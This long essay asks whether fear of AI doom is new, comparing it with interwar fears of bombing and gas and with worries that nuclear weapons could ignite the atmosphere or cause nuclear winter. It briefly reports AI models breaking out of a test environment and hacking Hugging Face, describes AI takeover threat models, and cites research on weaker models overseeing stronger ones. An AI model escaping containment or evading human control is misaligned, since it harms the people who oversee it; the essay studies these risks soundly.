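# Is the fear of AI doom new, or an older fear of catastrophe under a new name?

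## What it means to call AI doom an old fear

"AI doom" is the popular name for the possibility that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) calls such concerns "hardly new" and traces them to the years after the First World War. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, the security scholar Klare (2026) answers that a superintelligent AI is nothing like steam power or electricity, because it would pursue its own interests.

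Both men wrote in the weeks after Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Mueller was arguing against the alarmists, while Klare was arguing against the officials and executives who expect AI, like earlier inventions, to bring a golden age. People can use comparisons with the past to support optimism as easily as to dismiss fears, so it should be clear what anyone making such a comparison means by it.

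### The terms

An existential risk is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could rebuild. The Black Death is an example on a continental scale. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and Europe had recovered by the sixteenth century, according to a review of Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) in *The New York Review of Books*.

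A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Journalists use the word more loosely. Klare, for instance, applies it to models that replicate human intelligence. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover can be an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't kill everyone, because survivors with no say in their future have still lost their prospects.

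Most writers picture an AI takeover as sudden. Kasirzadeh also describes a slower route, in which smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation or economic instability, weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this route to the build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear arsenals. So someone who expects the slow route has more reason to liken AI to older dangers than someone who expects a sudden seizure of power.

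P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The number means little without a specific outcome and date. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gave both in September 2026 when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *AIpocalypse Now*, by the historian Ferguson (2026), mixes dated and undated estimates. In an informal experiment, Ferguson asked five chatbots for the probability that AI could kill all humans within ten years. Four gave figures, none higher than about 10%. The fifth, Gemini, declined to give its own but mentioned that some researchers' predictions exceed 50%. Ferguson then reported that the models put the chance of extinction by 2036 between below 10% and above 50%, although the upper figure had no date attached and was not any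 chatbot's own estimate.

Baseline risk, finally, is the risk of catastrophe that would exist if nobody built advanced AI. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about one in fifteen from everything else. This figure is rough because AI might also raise or lower the other risks, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or helping someone else stop it. It also rests on judgment more than data, because humanity has had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, which is too short a time to yield a reliable rate of catastrophe.

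### Ninety-nine percent and everyone

Much of the dispute over AI and the Cold War depends on whether extinction is just a very large catastrophe or something worse in kind. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, and supposed that most people would choose the one between peace and the 99% war.

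The death toll supports those who see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and the 100% war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the 100% war would kill a further 80 million. Parfit nevertheless believed that the second difference was "very much greater". He pointed out that the Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the 80 million survivors rebuilt, nearly all of human history might still lie ahead, and killing them too would prevent it.

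He expected agreement from two groups that agree on little else. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would mourn the lost future happiness, while people who care more about science, art and moral progress would mourn the lost future achievements. Both views assume that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they never could, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

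The review of *The Precipice* uses simple arithmetic to show how much weight this reasoning puts on extinction. If every century of civilization has the same value *V* and the same chance of extinction *r*, the expected value of the future is *V*/*r*. At a risk of one in six, that is 6*V*. Permanently cutting the risk to one in twelve raises it to 12*V*, so a reduction of about eight percentage points is worth as much as six centuries of civilization. The reviewer finds this alarming. He thinks people who reason this way risk becoming "moral slaves to that future" and will worry too little about climate change, which could do terrible harm without killing everyone, and too much about speculative dangers such as rogue AI.

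A more basic objection to Parfit is that human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Roberts (2025) describes this position in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. On this view, people who never come to exist have lost nothing, so killing everyone rather than 99% of people is worse mainly because of the 80 million additional deaths. Anyone who accepts this will be less impressed by the claim that AI, unlike nuclear war, might leave no survivors. Parfit's supporters, however, would still see the fear of losing everyone as different from the fear of losing nearly everyone, even though the two sound alike.

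### Three versions of the continuity claim

The continuity claim is that the fear of AI doom continues earlier fears of catastrophe rather than responding to a new danger. People make three versions of this claim, often together.

To call AI doom an old fear is to claim that it repeats an old cultural or psychological pattern. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this claim at length in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He argues that the fear of AI follows a pattern set by nuclear war, and that films from *Dr. Strangelove* to *Godzilla* taught audiences to expect uncontrolled science to destroy them. He also attributes the fear to a loss of faith in democracies' ability to manage change and to an internet where frightening stories attract larger audiences.

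Even if all of that is right, it doesn't establish the size of the risk, because a fear can follow an old pattern and still have a real object. Lewis himself holds that nuclear war did pose a real existential threat, so the first fear in his lineage was sound. He also decides on other grounds that those who warn about AI are wrong before he turns to their psychology. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," he writes, and he goes on to ask why they say it. Klare's insistence on novelty doesn't establish the size of the risk either, since a new danger can be small.

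The track-record argument does concern probability. The argument is that earlier predictions of doom failed, so this one probably will too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the usual examples: nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. The earlier alarms are the reference class, meaning the past cases a forecaster uses to get a base rate for a new one.

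According to the baseline argument, catastrophic risk was already high without AI, so AI adds little to it and may even reduce it. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both based arguments on the dangers people face without advanced AI.

The track-record argument and the baseline argument are hard to use together, as the Cold War shows. Mueller lists the fear of nuclear war among the failed predictions, which assumes the fear was exaggerated, while listing nuclear war among the reasons the world was already dangerous assumes the fear was justified. Suppose that in 1945 the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war by today was 1%. Then the people who predicted one were badly wrong, but nuclear war adds little to the baseline, and an AI risk of 10% would be ten times as large. If the chance was instead 50%, the baseline was enormous, but humanity had only an even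 chance of avoiding such a war, so its survival is poor evidence against the people who gave the warning.

Someone who wants to keep both arguments has two options. One is to say that the Cold War fear was exaggerated about extinction but justified about catastrophe. That view is coherent and may well be correct, but it only supports a high baseline of survivable disasters, which on Parfit's view can't simply be set against a risk of extinction. The other is to set nuclear war aside and find the baseline elsewhere. Ord does roughly this, giving nuclear war only a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. But a forecast of engineered pandemics is itself a prediction of doom, so anyone who accepts the track-record argument should discount it too.

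Lewis treats alarm over AI as the latest in a long line of false panics, but he exempts nuclear weapons as the one technology that could cause existential catastrophe. Since he accepts that one of these fears is justified, he needs a reason drawn from AI itself to group the fear of AI with the famine forecasts rather than with the fear of nuclear weapons.

### Testing an analogy

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a course at Harvard for officials who often drew on history and got it wrong. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a remedy. According to The New York Review of Books, it advises decision makers to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume, and only then to write down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. May's rule of thumb, which appears in the *Applied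 History Manifesto* from Harvard's Belfer Center, was that anyone who cannot list at least three likenesses and three differences should consult a historian.

Their treatment of the Korean War shows the kind of mistake the exercise can catch. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the League of Nations had failed to stop one aggressor after another. The comparison supported driving the invaders out and restoring the border, but it didn't support sending his forces on into the North, as Truman did next. China then entered the war. A list of differences would at least have shown him that he was going well beyond anything he thought the League should have done.

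A list of likenesses and differences can also mislead, because it depends on which dates the writer compares. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum comparing the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954, and found hardly any likenesses. France had been defending a colony, with half a million troops, in a war its public disliked. Neustadt and May objected to the choice of 1954, when France was close to defeat. In 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest commitment, France had looked much more like the United States of 1965. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are open to the same mistake. In 1945 one country had the bomb and no treaty limited it, while by the early 1980s two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads and a history of arms agreements.

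Sorting claims into known, unclear and presumed is useful in the current AI dispute. For what is known, Klare can cite the AI company OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a digital library of AI models. It is unclear how far behavior in a test of hacking skill predicts the behavior of much more capable systems. Klare presumes that a superintelligence would owe humans "zero loyalty." On the other side, it is known that the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, but it is unclear whether that was due to a stable system or to luck. The skeptic presumes that whatever saved the world then will also work on AI.

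*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) lists another tool from the book, Alexander's question: what new evidence would change the presumption? The question is useful for both sides. Klare's case would be weaker if very capable models reliably accepted confinement and shutdown, and the skeptic's would be weaker if records showed that only chance had prevented a nuclear launch.

This method does not produce a probability, but the Belfer Center's *Applied History* says it can discipline "snap judgments" that a situation is unprecedented or just like some earlier one. Neustadt and May's book never compares its cases with one another systematically, a weakness that the scholar Margaret Wyszomirski identified in a review summarized by Garzon (2023) in *Book Review of Thinking Time*. A comparison of doom alarms across a century needs to apply the same questions to each alarm.

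1. What mechanism did people fear?
2. How good was the evidence at the time?
3. Who raised the alarm?
4. What happened?
5. Did action change the outcome?

The words "at the time" matter in the second question because whether a forecast came true doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. The third question, about what the people who raised the alarm knew and what they stood to gain, is the easiest to abuse. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed talk of AI's dangers as a "hoax" on the grounds that the same people warn about climate change. That is an objection to the people giving the warning, and it doesn't address their evidence.

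The fifth question is the hardest because it concerns a history that nobody can observe. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for years and cause worldwide famine, a scenario known as nuclear winter. It never happened, but the reviewer of *The Precipice* credits the scenario with helping to move Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate cuts in their arsenals. If that is right, the warning was one reason no nuclear winter came, and counting it as a failed prediction would be a mistake.

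## The fear of air war and gas after 1918

After the First World War, many people in Europe and America came to believe that the next great war would destroy civilization. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but Palladium finds no popular prewar fear that technology would soon end the world. The new fear was based on recent experience, since both sides had used poison gas and German aircraft had bombed London.

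### The warnings

Winston Churchill gave one of the fullest accounts of the danger in *Shall We All Commit Suicide?*, a magazine essay of September 1924. *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (Freeman, 2010) cites the biographer Martin Gilbert's judgment that nothing else Churchill wrote at that time had as great an impact. Churchill argued that people had always been willing to exterminate one another but had until recently lacked the means. Early weapons such as clubs killed few people, and large armies ran out of food. Modern states had overcome these limits with credit, railways, mass education and science. He described the campaign the Allies had planned for 1919, with thousands of aircraft over German cities and a gas that German masks could not stop. The armistice prevented this campaign, but every war office kept its research.

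Churchill imagined that the next war could bring a new kind of explosive, pilotless aircraft guided onto cities by radio, anthrax to kill cattle and plague to infect whole districts. He wrote that humanity could, for the first time, bring about "its own extermination" with certainty. He thought that a war between equals might ruin the world, and that a decisive scientific lead would let one side enslave the other. His remedy was to strengthen the League of Nations.

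Churchill was minister of munitions in the last part of the war, so he was well placed to know the plans for 1919. His evidence for the rest was weaker. His passage on electrical rays that might bring down aircraft begins with a German acquaintance's remark that some people expected the next war to be fought with electricity.

The novelist H. G. Wells put more of the blame on human folly. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) collects passages in which Wells predicted that nations which had learned nothing from 1914 would stumble into new wars and hunger, and finally into extinction or a degradation "beyond our present understanding." He also expected a "scientific war" whose bombs would make the biggest of 1918 look like firecrackers.

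The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was much more worried about the atom than about gas. In 1925 he wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. Nobody yet knew how to use those forces. In *Callinicus*, also published in 1925, he argued that gas could be "the least cruel and the most effective of all methods of fighting," a line that The Spectator's *This Week's Books* (1925) quoted. According to his figures in Current Opinion's *Reconsidering Poison Gas as a Weapon* (1925), mustard gas killed one man for every forty it put out of action, while shells killed one in three.

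The most famous warning came on November 10, 1932, when Stanley Baldwin, who led the Conservative Party but was not then prime minister (Airminded, a history blog), told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." In Baldwin (1932), *A Fear for the Future*, he argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a town's defenders would have to divide the air around it into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. He asked his listeners to work out how many aircraft it would take to find bombers in a hundred cubic miles of cloud and fog. He concluded that the only defense was to kill more of the enemy's women and children, and faster.

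Baldwin ended by predicting that the next war would wipe out European civilization. That is a smaller claim than Churchill's or Wells's, because most of humanity would survive the ruin of Europe. He also saw a narrow way out. Governments might be able to abolish their air forces if they could control civil aviation so that nobody could turn airliners into bombers.

### The official forecasts

While politicians gave these warnings in public, British officials were estimating casualties in private. In *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Titmuss (1950) traces the estimates to the German raids of 1917 and 1918. In 1924 the Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, divided the casualties from sixteen night raids on London by the weight of the bombs. They got 52 casualties per ton, rounded this to 50, and assumed that a third of the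 casualties would die.

Officials then multiplied fifty casualties per ton by the tonnage they thought an enemy could drop, and their estimates of that tonnage kept growing. In 1924 the Air Staff expected 100 tons on London in the first day and less after that. By 1937 they expected 644 tons a day, and thought the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. By this formula, 3,500 tons would cause 175,000 casualties, including about 58,000 deaths.

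In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*. The multiplier gives this total for 600 tons of bombs a day. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

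The multiplier was poor evidence even by the standards of the time. Two of the sixteen raids caused more than 40% of the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works accounted for 123 of them. The count also included 130 people hit by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. The planners treated the multiplier as constant, although each day of bombing would leave fewer people in London to hit. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

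Other figures were much lower. The ratio for Britain as a whole in the First World War was 16 casualties per ton, though that average included places less crowded than London. In late 1938 the Home Office raised its multiplier to 72, based on raids on Barcelona that March, during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received data on Barcelona covering almost the entire war, which gave a ratio of 17.2. Titmuss could not tell from the files how much weight anyone gave to this.

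The forecast of mass panic rested on even less evidence. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the official figures, that meant three to four million psychiatric cases in six months. London's police commissioner asked for some 17,000 troops to control the expected exodus and prevent panic. Titmuss reviewed thousands of government papers and found little basis for the fear beyond "instinctive opinion."

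### What the bombing did

The mass attack on London came in September 1940, a year later than expected. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
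| Civilian deaths in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | 62,464 in the whole war |

The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians across Europe between 1939 and 1945. British planners had prepared for that many deaths in Britain alone in two months.

The toll was lower than feared partly because people took the warnings seriously. In the London region in early 1941, each ton of bombs caused about twenty casualties where more than forty people lived on an acre, and about three where fewer than five did. Moving people out of crowded districts therefore saved lives. Titmuss lists the government's protective measures among the likely reasons for the lower toll, along with the late start of the attack, the lack of research on explosives and an overestimate of German air strength. He also cautions that an attack as early and as heavy as the planners feared might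 have damaged morale more.

The planners had prepared for mass death and gave little thought to homeless survivors. The bombs drove thirty-five people out of their houses for every civilian they killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. Exaggeration may also have harmed British diplomacy. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to picture "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if Britain quarreled with Hitler.

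People who predicted future wars in the 1920s foresaw the weapons better than their effects. Air forces did bomb cities on a huge scale. The pilotless aircraft Churchill had described appeared in June 1944 as the German flying bomb, and more than 5,000 fell on London and southeastern England. He had also asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite. The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 were much larger than the bomb he imagined, but also much more powerful.

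Baldwin's geometric argument held up less well. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that in March 1936 a member asked whether better defenses had falsified his claim. Baldwin, by then prime minister, said only that there had been "valuable progress." Part of that progress was radar, so defenders no longer had to search the clouds by eye. Many bombers still got through, especially at night, but European civilization survived them. By Palladium's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

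The Second World War refuted the prediction that bombers and gas would end civilization. It hardly tested Haldane's fear of atomic weapons, because only one country had them, and only in the last weeks of the war.

### Why armies held back gas

The weapons people feared generally came into use, but gas was the main exception. In June 1925 twenty-eight countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper notes that armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, and takes this as a sign that action can work. But Japan used gas against Chinese forces, and Nazi Germany murdered prisoners in gas chambers on an enormous scale.

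The ban by itself is a weak explanation. At the Hague Conference of 1899, governments renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, but the armies of the First World War used gas anyway. Italy signed the Geneva Protocol and then sprayed mustard gas from low-flying aircraft in Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in the 1930s. Baldwin had said that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. His colleagues evidently agreed, since Britain had made 19.5 million gas-mask containers by the end of 1937.

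Deterrence fits the pattern better. Baldwin recalled that Britain had soon answered German gas with its own, and by 1939 the major European powers could expect the same from one another. Abyssinia could not retaliate, but it also had no anti-aircraft guns or fighters, so Italian pilots could fly low enough to spray gas. The case therefore fits equally well with the explanation that gas was used where it was militarily useful.

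The Spanish Civil War separates the two somewhat better. Very few civilians on the Republican side had gas masks, and Franco's Italian allies had just used gas in Africa, yet nobody gassed the Spanish towns. In *A.R.P.*, a book on air raid precautions written after he visited Spain, Haldane (1938) argued that this was because a given weight of explosive kills far more people than the same weight of gas. Gas seeps slowly into houses, and little of it reaches the upper floors.

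As evidence, Haldane cited an accident in the Hamburg docks. On a warm Sunday afternoon in May 1928, a tank holding eleven tons of phosgene, a lethal gas, burst without warning. About 300 people went to the hospital, and ten of them died. Aircraft would need about fifteen tons of bombs to deliver that much gas. Haldane reckoned that the same weight of high explosive would cause at least 600 casualties, a third to a half of them fatal. The comparison is rough because most of the Hamburg gas drifted over open ground, but he thought explosives were perhaps fifty times as deadly. He correctly predicted that nobody would use gas on a large scale against British towns.

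This reasoning applies better to cities than to battlefields. Gas had caused nearly 200,000 casualties in the British Army alone in the First World War, so generals had some reason to want it. But it took enormous quantities. In one night in March 1918 the Germans fired about 150,000 mustard gas shells into some twenty square miles, which made more sense against men in trenches than against armies on the move. Cities were probably spared mainly because gas was of little military use against them, while fear of retaliation may have mattered more on the battlefield. The Protocol gave governments another reason to hold back, but the Italian case suggests that it could not have restrained them on its own.

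### Harper's extinction panics

Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of extinction fears at Bates College, uses the 1920s to explain the mood of the 2020s. He thinks that people always worry about apocalypse, but that when science, technology and geopolitics change quickly, the worry spikes into a short, intense "extinction panic" that fades as people absorb the change. In the 1920s people feared machines as well as weapons, as in the play *R.U.R.*, where robots wipe out humanity.

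Harper sees these as elite panics, which prominent people create and spread because they worry about losing their privileges as society changes. In the 1920s these people included eugenicists, right-leaning politicians such as Churchill and socialist scientists such as Haldane. Today, he says, they are politicians, executives and technologists. They share a belief that humans are too violent and selfish to save themselves, and Harper considers that belief dangerous because it discourages people from trying.

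The interwar record supports Harper only in part. The fear of air war did not fade as people got used to aircraft, and official estimates of the expected attack climbed from 1922 until war began in 1939. Famous men did voice the fear, but Titmuss found no substantial difference between what officials and ordinary people expected, and the government kept most of its plans secret until after the Munich crisis of 1938. Harper also makes the alarmists more fatalistic than they were. Churchill described the years of exhaustion after the war as "a final chance" for nations to control their destinies, and called support for the League "the duty of all."

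Harper's title makes his essay easy to cite for the same-fear claim, but the essay itself gives that claim little support. He writes that the nuclear fears of the Cold War "were grounded in all-too-real threats," and that today's fears are not baseless just because they echo those of the 1920s. He calls today's problems "fundamentally new" and wants well-funded government programs and international cooperation on AI. Anyone who cites him to dismiss the risk from AI has to ignore these points. His essay gives more support to the track-record argument, since he says that predictions of doom are often wrong and that people don't appear to be very good at making them.

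He doesn't explain how someone in the middle of a panic could tell which fears were sound. Churchill put the electrical rays and the orange-sized bomb in the same paragraph, and in 1924 both were speculation.

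## Whether nuclear weapons could end humanity

Haldane's fear that people would annihilate themselves with the forces inside the atom became a practical concern in 1942, when American physicists began to plan a bomb. Scientists have since studied two ways nuclear weapons might end humanity. A single explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere, or smoke from cities destroyed in a nuclear war might block the sun and starve the survivors. Physicists have ruled out the burning atmosphere but still disagree about the smoke after more than forty years.

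### The burning atmosphere

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might also set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. Nuclei repel one another, but in very hot air they move fast enough to collide and fuse. If fusing nitrogen released enough energy to make the next layer of air fuse, the reaction might spread around the Earth.

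At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought it very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, still took a train to Chicago to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work on plutonium. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Bethe's estimates indicated that the first bomb would not make the air hot or dense enough for such a reaction, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

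The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. They reasoned much as one would about an ordinary fire, which spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" first estimated the energy gained from nitrogen fusion, using the most dangerous value wherever a measurement was lacking. It assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the energy from the most energetic reaction it considered likely, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. It also assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei fuse if they hit each other hard enough to overcome their repulsion. Later measurements showed that fusion is less likely than that.

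Then they worked out the energy lost. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. The electrons swerve as they pass other nuclei and give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, the energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The reaction can sustain itself only if the ratio of energy losses to gains falls below one. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The ratio shrank as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

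The physicists called this thin margin of 1.6 disquieting, but it applies only to air that has already reached 100 billion degrees, and nuclear explosions heat air to a few million. The heated region would also have to be large. The helium nuclei that carry the energy travel about 57 meters before they stop, so they would fly out of a smaller fireball and lose their energy to the cold air outside. A bomb would have to fission well over a thousand tonnes of material to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to 100 billion degrees, even if all the energy went into the air, and the physicists thought that at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about a kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

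They found that even if someone did build a bomb that large, another effect would put out the reaction as it spread. In a very big fireball, X-rays hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off some of the electrons' energy, which adds to the heat the fireball loses.

It is unclear how much of this the scientists had worked out before Trinity. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. At the test, people joked about the danger, and Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But when the flash lasted much longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

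### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Writers have since misreported the number. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives it as three in 100,000, ninety times the Guardian's figure.

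The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that the figure came from any calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large." Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck.

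If so, Compton was willing to accept a considerable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is equivalent, on average, to about 7,000 deaths. Kent calculates that governments' existing radiation standards would allow an extinction risk of at most about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations are ignored. Compton's limit was about three billion times higher, although he set it during a world war in which he feared a German bomb.

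There is a way to make sense of such a figure, even though it can't have come out of the physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

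Suppose a study puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Compton presented his number to Buck as the result of a calculation, though it would be reasonable as a guess about how far to trust his colleagues.

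### Castle Bravo

The same laboratory seriously underestimated the power of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of about five megatons, equivalent to five million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was fifteen. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to feed the fusion reaction and left lithium-7 out of their model, but lithium-7 also fed the reaction when fast neutrons hit it.

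According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of doomsday fears about particle colliders, the explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and reached ships outside the calculated danger zone. Fallout also sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A later test in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded eleven megatons, triple the predicted yield, because of the same mistake.

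An error that large would exceed LA-602's safety factor of 1.6. It would barely affect the other obstacle, since a bomb three times as powerful as expected is still tens of millions of times too small. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the actual yield, while the physicists of 1946 deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the reactions included in a calculation doesn't help if the dangerous one is left out, as the lithium-7 reaction was for Castle Bravo. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

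Evidence that didn't depend on their model settled the matter. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, the experimenters did not learn directly why anyone wanted the data. The Soviet Union's fifty-megaton bomb of 1961 was more than two thousand times as powerful as Trinity, and it did not ignite the atmosphere.

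The fear returned in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited Compton's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, answered in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that ignition was "completely impossible." His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, with reaction rates far above the measured ones. The burning stopped in a fraction of a second, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. The reaction also died out when they simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily there. Batzel added that nitrogen stays hot in stars for billions of years, and astronomers have never seen it burn abnormally fast.

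### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, told The Guardian in 2025 that AI companies should do what Compton is supposed to have done and calculate the risk. He called the figure they should calculate a "Compton constant," the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules. He said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

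Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, are more cautious. They measured how often weaker language models succeeded in keeping stronger ones in check in simple games. They hope that experiments in more realistic settings will one day yield an estimate of the Compton constant. They describe the story about Compton himself as "apocryphal."

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction by AI from past cases, because no past case is similar enough. Physicists can deduce probabilities from theory, but there is no theory of AI from which to deduce this one. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* uses the mathematics of probability to argue, similarly, that for events like this there is no single estimate that the evidence obliges everyone to accept.

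The 1946 calculation supports the objection. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they could use the known size of the nuclei to set a plausible upper limit on the rate. Tegmark has no such limit for what a superintelligence could do. Win rates in games between today's models don't provide one, because a future system might use a strategy that none of those models tried. Tegmark's 90% is therefore a judgment expressed as a number, much like Compton's figure.

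But the objection also applies to anyone who puts the risk near zero. If Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is right that "there's no scientific way to determine the odds," then nobody can offer the kind of reassurance Batzel could in 1975. The physicists of 1942 also lacked the data they needed, and they treated that as a reason to investigate.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

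The argument for nuclear winter has many more steps than the argument for a burning atmosphere. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Burning fuel, plastics and asphalt give off black soot, and intense fires carry some of it above the clouds. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise into the stratosphere. There is no rain there to wash it out, so it can stay for years and spread around the world. The soot blocks some of the sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail, even in countries that no bomb has hit.

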